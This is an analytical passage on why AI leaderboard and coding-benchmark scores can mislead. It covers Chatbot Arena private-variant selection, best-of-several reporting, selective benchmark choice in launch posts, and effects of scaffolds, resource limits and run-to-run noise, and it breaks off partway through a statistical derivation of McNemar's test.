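*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest record of this kind of selection. It covers Chatbot Arena, also known as LM Arena, where visitors compare chat answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which each system $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$ and beats system $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. On the usual scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

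The researchers combined several sets of records covering two million of these contests, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unannounced models, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, including anonymous models' replies about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 launch, and another 16 from Meta on the site's separate leaderboard for images. They also counted ten from Google and found none from academic laboratories.

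When Llama 4 came out, its Maverick model went to second place. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, *TechCrunch* noted at the time that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", and users wondered why the model they could use didn't seem that good.

Singh and colleagues could see that the private variants existed but not how they scored, so they can't say how much Meta gained. They tried to estimate the gain in two other ways. One was a simulation, for which they give two inconsistent results: a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from twenty. By the formula above, the first implies an $s$ of 65 points and the second an $s$ of 27. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the variance arbitrarily and that the size of the effect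 depends on it. The objection is right, so the simulation shows that selection raises scores but not by how much.

The other was an experiment on the live site. Researchers from Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, submitted two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is also true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the models are identical. The intervals were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, $s$ was about 10 points, and the best score among 27 identical copies would be inflated by about 20.

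LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests, with 3,000 votes collected. That corresponds to an $s$ of about 5, half the noise in Cohere's experiment, which is plausible because more votes mean less noise. As LMArena points out, the bias fades as new votes arrive after the launch, but it does so gradually. If the first 3,000 votes carry an 11-point bias and the next 3,000 carry none, pooling them leaves a bias of about 5 points. Launch announcements quote the early score, when the bias is largest.

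The better defense of private testing is that it helps developers find their best model. LMArena argues that any sizable gain has to come from a real improvement. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, its operators said that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Cohere submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is about twice what noise alone would typically produce, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the variants.

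The value of training on Arena data depends on whether the model also improves at other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On 500 held-out Arena questions, judged by another AI model, the win rate against a standard rival rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data improved answers to the kind of question that Arena visitors ask but did not raise MMLU scores. LMArena points out that the 500 questions are a fixed set with no human votes, so the result does not directly measure a gain on the live leaderboard.

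Developers did not have equal access to LMArena's data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that large companies tend to have the best models. It also denied favoritism in private testing, saying that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

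### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per provider at a time. LMArena agreed to neither in its reply. It kept its rule of listing only publicly available models and promised to disclose that everyone may test several variants. It also said that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. By the derivation above, ten variants give about three quarters of the inflation that 27 do, so a provider could test ten, avoid the label and keep most of the benefit.

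Arena, as the site is now called, has since adopted firmer rules on the Maverick problem. Under the policy it updated on 30 April 2026, a provider must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it intends to release. The score is preliminary until the public release. If the provider releases a different model, or doesn't release the model within two weeks, Arena removes the tested model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

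Little of this applies directly to coding. A friendly tone does not raise a model's score on a test suite, and SWE-bench tasks are public, so no company gets a larger share of them from the operators. But reporting only the best of several variants still inflates the score, and in some respects coding benchmarks offer less protection against it. New votes correct Arena scores whether the developer wants it or not, while a SWE-bench Verified score in a launch post stays as it is unless somebody pays to run the model again. Arena's operators also know how many variants each company has tested there, but when a developer runs a coding benchmark on its own machines, nobody outside the company sees how many it tried.

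### Headline scores from several attempts

Some launch posts disclose that a score depends on selecting among a model's attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified, from February 2025, was one such score. Anthropic reported more three months later in *Introducing Claude 4*, which explains how these "high compute" results are produced. The model attempts each task several times. Anthropic discards any patch that breaks the tests visible in the codebase, and a separate scoring model picks one of the remaining patches. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts.

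| Model | Single attempt | Parallel attempts | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 21% |

The choice here happens task by task and without access to the hidden tests, so the gain should reappear when someone repeats the whole procedure, unlike the gain from picking the luckiest of ten runs. A customer with enough money could in principle get the same benefit. The higher score therefore measures a real ability, but that of a larger and more expensive system, so it isn't comparable to a rival's score from a single attempt.

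At these two launches, the extra attempts widened an existing lead. Towards AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenAI's o1 (48.9%) and o3-mini (49.3%). It gives Claude's single-attempt score as 62.3%, which counts the 11 omitted tasks as failures. Claude leads o3-mini by 13 points with single attempts and by 21 with parallel ones, though both of its scores are below the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3. Opus 4 scored 72.5% with single attempts, already above the 69.1% that OpenAI reported for o3 in its later comparisons.

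The ranking of models can change when the higher score is quoted by itself. Anthropic's product page *The best AI for developers* put "70.3%" at the top with the caption "Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads on SWE-bench Verified", which doesn't mention parallel attempts. Someone who remembered only Sonnet 4's 80.2% would have placed it five points above GPT-5, which scored 74.9%, although Sonnet 4 was about two points behind on single attempts.

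Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025) called the presentation arguably misleading because customers could not use the configuration behind the higher scores. It suggests that models can be compared fairly in the form users will get, at each model's peak, or grouped by the amount of computation per question. Developers rarely publish enough information for the last two, so Interconnects compares the standard scores and ignores the shaded extensions of the bars. This is good advice for someone choosing a product, although it understates what a model can do if its developer later sells the parallel mode.

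### Which benchmarks make the launch post

Companies can choose which benchmarks to feature, just as they can choose which runs to report, but with benchmarks readers can sometimes see part of what the company passed over. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) has a short table at the top, with two rows for coding, and a much longer set of tables at the bottom. In the short table, GPT-5.5 scores 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also scores 73.1% on an internal OpenAI benchmark that has no scores for rivals. Only the lower tables include SWE-Bench Pro, on which Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 64.3% to 58.6%. The main text mentions GPT-5.5's 58.6% but compares it only with "previous models".

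The same pattern appears throughout the post. The lower tables contain 24 rows in which at least one rival has a score. An OpenAI model (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 or one of their Pro versions) has the highest score in 16 of them, and a rival does in the other eight. The short table repeats eight of the 24 rows, and an OpenAI model leads in every one. If OpenAI had picked those eight rows at random, its models would lead in all of them less than 2% of the time.

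The choice may still be honest. OpenAI may have picked the abilities it considers most important, and a company is likely to train hardest for those. All the unfavorable rows also appear further down the page. But the short table isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better model for coding, since it leads on only one of the two public coding benchmarks in the post.

The gap on Terminal-Bench may also be partly due to the setup. OpenAI ran its own models at the "xhigh" effort setting, while Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench with thinking disabled. If OpenAI copied the 69.4% from Anthropic, the row compares a model that reasoned at length with one that did not.

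Anthropic has been selective too. Interconnects lists seven benchmarks in the Claude 4 announcement and eleven in a recent announcement for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google included LiveCodeBench and Aider Polyglot, two popular coding tests that Anthropic left out. Interconnects also reports that Claude 4 did worse than Claude 3.7 on some popular coding benchmarks, but doesn't name them. Anthropic's narrower list may reflect a change of aim, since the company said at the Claude 3.7 launch that it was optimizing somewhat less for competition problems and more for the way businesses use models. It may also reflect a wish to avoid publishing poor results, and the list alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

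A company can have good reasons for dropping a benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after it found flawed tests and signs that models had memorized solutions. Anthropic kept reporting Verified, Pro and Multilingual for Opus 4.7, but disclosed in a footnote that its screens for memorization had flagged some of the problems. It added that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 holds when it excludes any problem that shows signs of memorization. That check helps in comparing the two Claude models, but it does not settle the comparison with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same announcement, because those models may have memorized different problems, or fewer.

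Another footnote to that launch went against Anthropic's interest. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic had originally reported 66.6 for Opus 4.6. It then found better settings for its scaffold and raised the old model's score to 73.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tables list Opus 4.7 at 73.1. Had Anthropic left the old number in place, the new model would have seemed 6.5 points better than its predecessor instead of slightly worse. (Anthropic had experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, so a slight drop is believable.)

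### Benchmarks that outsiders cannot run

OpenAI describes Expert-SWE, the internal benchmark in its short table, as a set of long coding tasks that it estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 68.5%. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* noted that without outside scores, the comparison is only between a model and its predecessor. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks either, so readers can't tell whether a 4.6-point difference is large; on 100 tasks, it would amount to fewer than five tasks.

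Anthropic was already citing such a benchmark in June 2024, when it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 64% on an internal coding evaluation, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, according to Papernotes. Lately, launch posts have also begun to quote results from customers' private tests. The Opus 4.7 announcement includes 28 endorsements, several with numbers. One company reported "13%" more tasks resolved on its own 93-task benchmark, without specifying whether that means 13 percentage points or 13% of the earlier figure. Rakuten reported three times as many production tasks solved. Cursor, the maker of a widely used coding tool, reported 70% on its CursorBench, up from 58% for Opus 4.6. Each figure may be right, but Anthropic chose which customers to quote and would be unlikely to include one that saw no improvement.

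There is still a good case for private tests, and CursorBench is the best example. Cursor builds its tasks from its engineers' daily work. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it, and the pair becomes a test item, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). The task descriptions are deliberately short and vague because developers talk to coding agents that way. Since the tasks come from private sessions, their solutions are much less likely to be in a model's training data than those from a public project, and Cursor refreshes the set regularly, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* says that Cursor built the benchmark after its staff noticed that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new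 models. The article, which promotes Anthropic's own model, calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge".

Cursor also sells its own models, which makes it a less neutral judge. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 placed third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but came ahead of both on CursorBench when all the models used their default settings in Cursor's command-line tool. The change in order has at least three possible causes. Cursor may have trained Composer on work similar to the test, the default settings may lower the other models' scores, or Composer may be better at the work Cursor's customers do. An outsider would need to see the tasks to find out which.

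Cursor's more recent conduct is somewhat reassuring. Its table for CursorBench 4.0 has had Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in first place, and it gives every effort level its own row instead of showing only the best. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 scores 57.8% and costs $13.43 per task. Two settings lower, it scores 56.0% and costs $3.97. A launch post would probably have given only the 57.8% score. LLM Reference, a site that copies the table, also records Cursor's warning that Grok 4.5 had an advantage from its training data.

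People who run small private tests can also choose which results to report. The media company Every tested how well models could rewrite a badly built codebase and gave GPT-5.5 a score of 62.5 "on its best run", while Opus 4.7 scored in the low 30s. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of about 30 points, so the ranking is probably right for that test. If the gap had been three points, the use of a best run would have been enough reason to disregard it.

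An internal benchmark is most convincing when it is used for its original purpose. OpenAI can use Expert-SWE to check whether its newest model is an improvement, and Cursor can use CursorBench to help decide which models to offer. Anyone who uses either to rank companies has to trust the company that holds the tasks. SWE-Bench Pro's private and held-back tasks are an attempt at a compromise, since the benchmark's makers don't sell a coding model that competes on it.

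### What the record cannot contain

As with mismatched comparisons, the only known cases are those that a developer disclosed or an outsider noticed. Anthropic appears often here partly because its footnotes are long, so judging developers by the number of their admissions would penalize those that are more open.

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private models only because Chatbot Arena shows unannounced models to the public, and even then the scores stayed hidden. Nobody outside the companies knows how many checkpoints of a model were run on SWE-bench Verified before launch, or whether the announced score came from the first run or the best of many. A developer that fixes its model and setup in advance and publishes an average might not inflate its score at all. Publishing the best of ten runs, with a standard deviation of one point, would inflate the score by about 1.5 points, which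 is more than many of the leads that companies announce.

Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every submission permanently. A rule like that can work where the leaderboard's operators run the test, but it can't cover the runs that a company makes on its own machines. The best available check on those runs is an outside test of the released model, although a lower score there could also come from a different setup.

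## Experiments that change one part of the setup

When an outside test gives a model a lower score than its developer reported, the test may have used a different scaffold, a smaller machine or a lower reasoning setting, or the difference may be due to chance. To find out how many points each of these accounts for, researchers keep the model and tasks fixed and change one part of the setup at a time.

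### Scaffolds

The idea that the scaffold matters goes back to SWE-agent, which Princeton researchers built in 2024 and tested with GPT-4 Turbo. They replaced the ordinary command line with commands designed for the model, and *DeltaSelect* (2026) credits them with showing that this interface "materially affects performance". Companies now use that claim to sell scaffolds.

Augment Code sells a coding agent called Auggie. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51.80% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks in Auggie, 50.21% in Cursor and 49.75% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Scale AI, which made the benchmark, had measured 45.89% for the same model in SWE-agent. Joobandi attributes Auggie's lead to its index of the codebase, which can find relevant code that a text search misses.

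There are reasons to doubt this. Augment ran the comparison itself and doesn't say how many times. Joobandi writes that Auggie solved 15 more tasks than Cursor and 17 more than Claude Code, although the percentages imply 12 and 15. The strongest reason comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, whose *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives Opus 4.5 51.4% in Terminus 2, which offers the model a command line and no special tools. That is three tasks fewer than Auggie solved. Opus 4.5 evidently doesn't need a special index to score about 51%, so something else probably held it back in Scale's test. It may have been the cost and turn limits, which vary between rows of Scale's leaderboard according to Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks*. Augment had already concluded in *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* that Verified scores are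 "largely driven by the quality of the foundation model".

These comparisons lack a control in which the same scaffold is run twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, without internet access, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the results of two runs of the same model typically differed on 13% of the tasks, whether the scaffold was the same or different. Results from two different models in the same scaffold differed on 26%. No scaffold was reliably better on average. Four of the models also attempted the rest of the benchmark, where scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average.

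When two runs disagree, the gains and losses mostly cancel. If $n$ tasks change outcome and each is equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$ tasks. If runs on SWE-Bench Pro also disagree on 13% of tasks, or 95 of the 731, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{95}$, about 10 tasks. Auggie's leads of 12 and 15 tasks would then be not much larger than the gap Augment could have expected from running one agent twice.

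Liu and Han did find some real scaffold effects. On the larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode does not continue a response that reaches the output limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended that way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode was the best of the three on the hard tasks. It solved 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the easier tasks, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were less than two points apart.

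Changing the scaffold can change the order of models. In mini-SWE-agent, HY4-Preview solved an average of 25 of the hard tasks over two runs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 20.5. In OpenCode, DeepSeek led by 27 to 22.5, and in Claude Code they tied at 23.5. With so few tasks, chance may explain part of the change. Claude Opus 5.5 beat every other model by at least 11 tasks in all three scaffolds, so changing the scaffold reordered models with similar scores but did not change which model came first.

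Some studies report much larger gaps, but their causes often don't apply to a typical leaderboard. Liu and Han cite a study in which one model's scores varied by 27 points across five scaffolds. One scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the study partly measured how carefully someone had connected each scaffold. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, produced a large effect by limiting the model to reading about 20,000 tokens (fragments of words) at once. One version of the scaffold shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled. It solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for a version that kept everything, a gain of 17 percentage points. When the model could read more at once, the two versions scored about the same on Verified and Pro.

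In two 2026 studies, models did not consistently do better in their own maker's scaffold. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared these scaffolds with a neutral alternative, the general evaluation tool Inspect, on 570 cases with three attempts at each. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in the scaffold associated with it, GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its own, and Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant benefit from Claude Code for Opus 4.5, or from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for GPT-5. METR measures how long a task a model can handle, in terms of the time a person would need, so its result can't be converted into benchmark points.

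The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, also from Princeton, has a contrary example. It ran agents through one cost-controlled evaluation system across nine benchmarks, including CORE-Bench Hard. On that benchmark, Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold that used Claude Code than in the leaderboard's earlier scaffold, according to Future AGI. Part of that gain came from correcting grading errors by hand rather than from the change of scaffold. The leaderboard has since stopped adding new models.

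### Memory and time limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, but testers enforce the recommendation differently. Anthropic's machines guaranteed each task the recommended amount and killed any task that exceeded it, while the official leaderboard's machines allowed tasks to exceed it briefly. Anthropic noticed that its scores didn't match the leaderboard's. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports the results of running one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

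The score rose by 6 points from the strictest resource limits to the loosest. Raising the limits to three times the recommended resources cut crashes and similar errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not detectably change the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further cut errors by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 because the agent could now use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out.

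The task `bn-fit-modify`, which involves fitting a statistical model, shows how a memory limit could reverse the ranking of two models. Some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which doesn't require that much memory. Anthropic found that extra resources helped several of its own models by different amounts, but it did not test other companies' models rigorously, and the experiment did not demonstrate a reversal.

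SWE-bench is less sensitive. Anthropic ran 227 of its tasks ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removed the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and scores rose by roughly 5 to 10 points across models. They found that the Qwen team publishes scores obtained without these limits, while the other developers they checked keep the limits in place. Comparing these published scores directly could overstate Qwen's relative performance by several points.

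In response to Anthropic's findings, Terminal-Bench's maintainers set the time limit for every task in version 4.0 to eight hours. The leading models now rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, so a time limit that hardly affects one model can still cause another to fail some tasks.

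Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is based mainly on tests of Claude models on one benchmark. The 3-point threshold is probably too high for SWE-bench, where memory matters less, and too low where one developer removed the limits and another did not. Anthropic has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because its service responds more slowly when busy, but it has not measured the effect.

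### Reasoning effort and token budgets

Fewer experiments change only the reasoning setting. Liu and Han turned off thinking for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hard tasks. The model lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but gained 2.2 in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. The loss amounts to five tasks and the gains to one or two, so this is weak evidence about the effect of thinking, but it suggests that the effect depends on the scaffold.

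Leaderboards that list several effort levels are a rougher guide. In Cursor's table, for example, Opus 5.5 gained little from maximum effort. On Senior SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark, Ehrenberg (2026) reports the same leading score, 34.7%, for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 at "high" and GPT-5.6 Sol at "xhigh". Each company defines its own effort levels, so models with the same label may not do the same amount of work.

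A larger token budget helps only if the model was running out of tokens. METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the result barely changed. But in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to Future AGI's description of an OpenAI guide.

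The choice of scaffold can affect how many tokens a model uses far more than it affects the score. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. Each model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. But one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose, although some of that difference may come from how each one counts tokens. The two models ranked in the same order in every scaffold.

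In Liu and Han's experiment with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. A leaderboard that reports only the share solved would rank Claude Code, the more expensive scaffold, first.

### Chance

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when the same setup is run repeatedly. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's choices are). They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored between 28.8%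 and 32.4% in one scaffold.

Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic, and their standard deviations were often above 1.5 points. Small rounding differences and the way servers batch requests can change a word early in a run, and the agent may then take a different approach. Setting the temperature to zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4% in the same scaffold, but did not affect Devstral-2.

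If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two identical agents will finish at least two points apart about 35% of the time. The number of runs each system needs for a reliable comparison is approximately

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of a run and $d$ is the true difference in points. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $s = 1.5$, a two-point difference takes about 9 runs and a one-point difference about 36, the same numbers that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes from Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis.

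The noise is smaller for today's best models because they solve nearly every task every time. A run on $N$ tasks with an average score of $p$ can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. On Verified, that limit is 2.1 points for a model averaging 34%, but less than 0.8 points for one averaging 97%. But the best models' leads have also shrunk. The top three models in Vals AI's September 2026 results were within 0.8 points of each other, so single runs could still put them in the wrong order.

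Most of the variation comes from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of the model GLM-5.1, with an identical setup, on a benchmark with 32 test points. The model passed 15 points in every run and failed one in every run. Results on the other 16 changed between runs, yet the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100.

An ordinary significance test doesn't always protect against this. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Someone who had done only the second run would have reported a scaffold effect.

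### One scaffold for every model

Repeating runs reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of differences in setup. The usual remedy for those is to test every model in the same scaffold, as SWE-bench's "bash only" board does with mini-SWE-agent and a single prompt. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the board's results partly because the models' developers had not produced them. Opus 4.5 led with 76.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 at 75.8% and Opus 4.6 at 75.6%, a difference of only six tasks between first and last of the four. Even here, the first three entries are labelled "high reasoning" and Opus 4.6 is not, so Opus 4.5 may have scored higher than Opus 4.6 because of its effort setting.

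Running every model in the same scaffold means that scaffold differences can't explain a gap between their scores, but evaluators still have to choose which scaffold to use. For SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS uses Terminus 2, with the same machine and time limits for every model. Scale has run several newer models in mini-SWE-agent, and Future AGI lists their scores. CAIS and Scale disagree about which of these models is better.

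| SWE-Bench Pro scores | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own figures | 57.7% | 53.4% |
| CAIS, in Terminus 2 | 50.5% | 56.7% |
| Scale, in mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% |

Opus leads by 6 points in CAIS's test and trails by 7 in Scale's, although both scaffolds have the model work mainly through a command line. The scaffold may not be the only cause, because CAIS blocked GitHub and hid the projects' later history so that models could not look up the fixes, and the reasoning settings may also have differed. Still, running every model in the same scaffold does not by itself make either board a neutral measurement.

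CAIS's own checks show that Terminus 2 puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. When CAIS ran them in Codex instead, GPT-5.4 gained 4 points, GPT-5.4 mini 12 and GPT-5.4 nano 15. Nano overtook mini, which had been slightly ahead in Terminus 2. The order of two models also changes on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 83.4% and Fable 5 in Claude Code 83.1%, but in Terminus 2 Fable 5 leads by 80.4% to 78.2%. The margins of error are about two points either way, so either lead could be due to chance.

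Bjarnason and colleagues' data contain a more extreme case. DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 score almost the same, 34.4% and 34.9%, in a scaffold called R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. In nano-agent, a scaffold that the researchers wrote and that neither model had been trained in, Devstral-2 scores 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%. Anyone who compared the models only in R2E-Gym would have missed this 32-point difference.

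Even giving every model the same prompt can be unfair. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models did better when told to aim for a large number of tool calls, such as 50 or more. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number. As a compromise, the researchers, who work at Amazon, used one scaffold with small adjustments for each model family. Over five runs per model, it matched or beat the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 cases, counting a published score as matched if it fell within the 95% confidence interval. A single adaptable scaffold can therefore reach most published scores, although this standard is lenient for comparing models separated by only a point or two.

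Epoch AI makes a smaller concession on SWE-bench Verified, where its scaffold is a simple loop but offers file-editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats. Epoch AI also publishes results from Claude Code and Codex. For command-line tasks, Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* lists each score under a combination of model and agent.

The other objection to a common scaffold is that hardly any customers use it. DeepSWE's makers acknowledge this trade-off, according to *DeltaSelect*. But benchmarking the real product doesn't fully reproduce what customers get either. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, the model often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Codex and Claude Code are mostly used by people who check on the work and answer questions. METR suggests this as one reason the two products did no better than its own simpler scaffolds.

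An experiment that changes only the scaffold or the memory limit, and repeats its runs, can establish that the change moved the score. Applying that result to a published ranking is harder, because the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differ by five to seven points. A difference in scaffold could explain most of that gap, since moving GPT-5.5 from Terminus 2 to Codex raises its score on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard by about 5 points. But Anthropic's own experiment on version 2.0 found that memory limits can change scores by 6 points. Finding out which was responsible would require running GPT-5.5 in both companies' setups and changing one thing at a time.

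## Statistical reanalysis of published rankings

Some questions about a ranking can be answered without rerunning any system. The maintainers of the SWE-bench leaderboards publish which tasks the system behind every entry solved, so anyone can check whether one system's lead over another is larger than luck would produce.

### The error in a single score

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are a sample, and its makers could have ended up with 500 different ones that were just as good. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as random draws from a huge imaginary pool and asks how far the score on the sample is likely to be from the score on the whole pool. If a system solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the typical size of that error, the standard error, is

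$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 71% to 79%.

The same formula gave the upper limit on how much identical runs can differ. Here it covers two sources of random variation together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise (which tasks are in the benchmark) and prediction noise (which answers the model happens to give). Running a system more times reduces only the prediction noise.

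The standard error is larger on smaller benchmarks. For a system that scores 75% with one attempt per task, it is 4.1 points on DeepSWE's 113 tasks and 4.6 points on Terminal-Bench's 89. DeepSWE's four attempts per task reduce the error somewhat, but Meta's 1.4-point lead over Opus 5 in September 2026 still looks very small by comparison.

To compare two systems, one could combine their standard errors. For two scores near 75% on Verified, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1.9^2+1.9^2}$, or 2.7 points, and a lead would have to exceed 5.4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. This method is stricter than necessary because it treats the scores as if they came from different tests.

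### Comparing two systems task by task

When two systems attempt the same tasks, a task that both solve, or both fail, gives no information about which is better. Only the tasks that one solves and the other fails matter. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference between systems A and B is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

and the last term reduces the error because systems tend to find the same tasks hard. Wang measured this for all pairs of systems on many benchmarks, including Verified, and found a convenient rule of thumb: the error of a paired difference is about the same as the error of one score. On Verified that means 1.9 points instead of 2.7.

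The standard paired test for results that are either right or wrong is McNemar's test, from 1947. Suppose two systems disagree on 61 tasks, which is typical for neighbours near the top of Verified. If neither system is better, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often 61 fair tosses would come out at least as unevenly as the real split. If the system that wins fewer of the disagreements wins $c$ of them, then

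$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{61}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{61},$$

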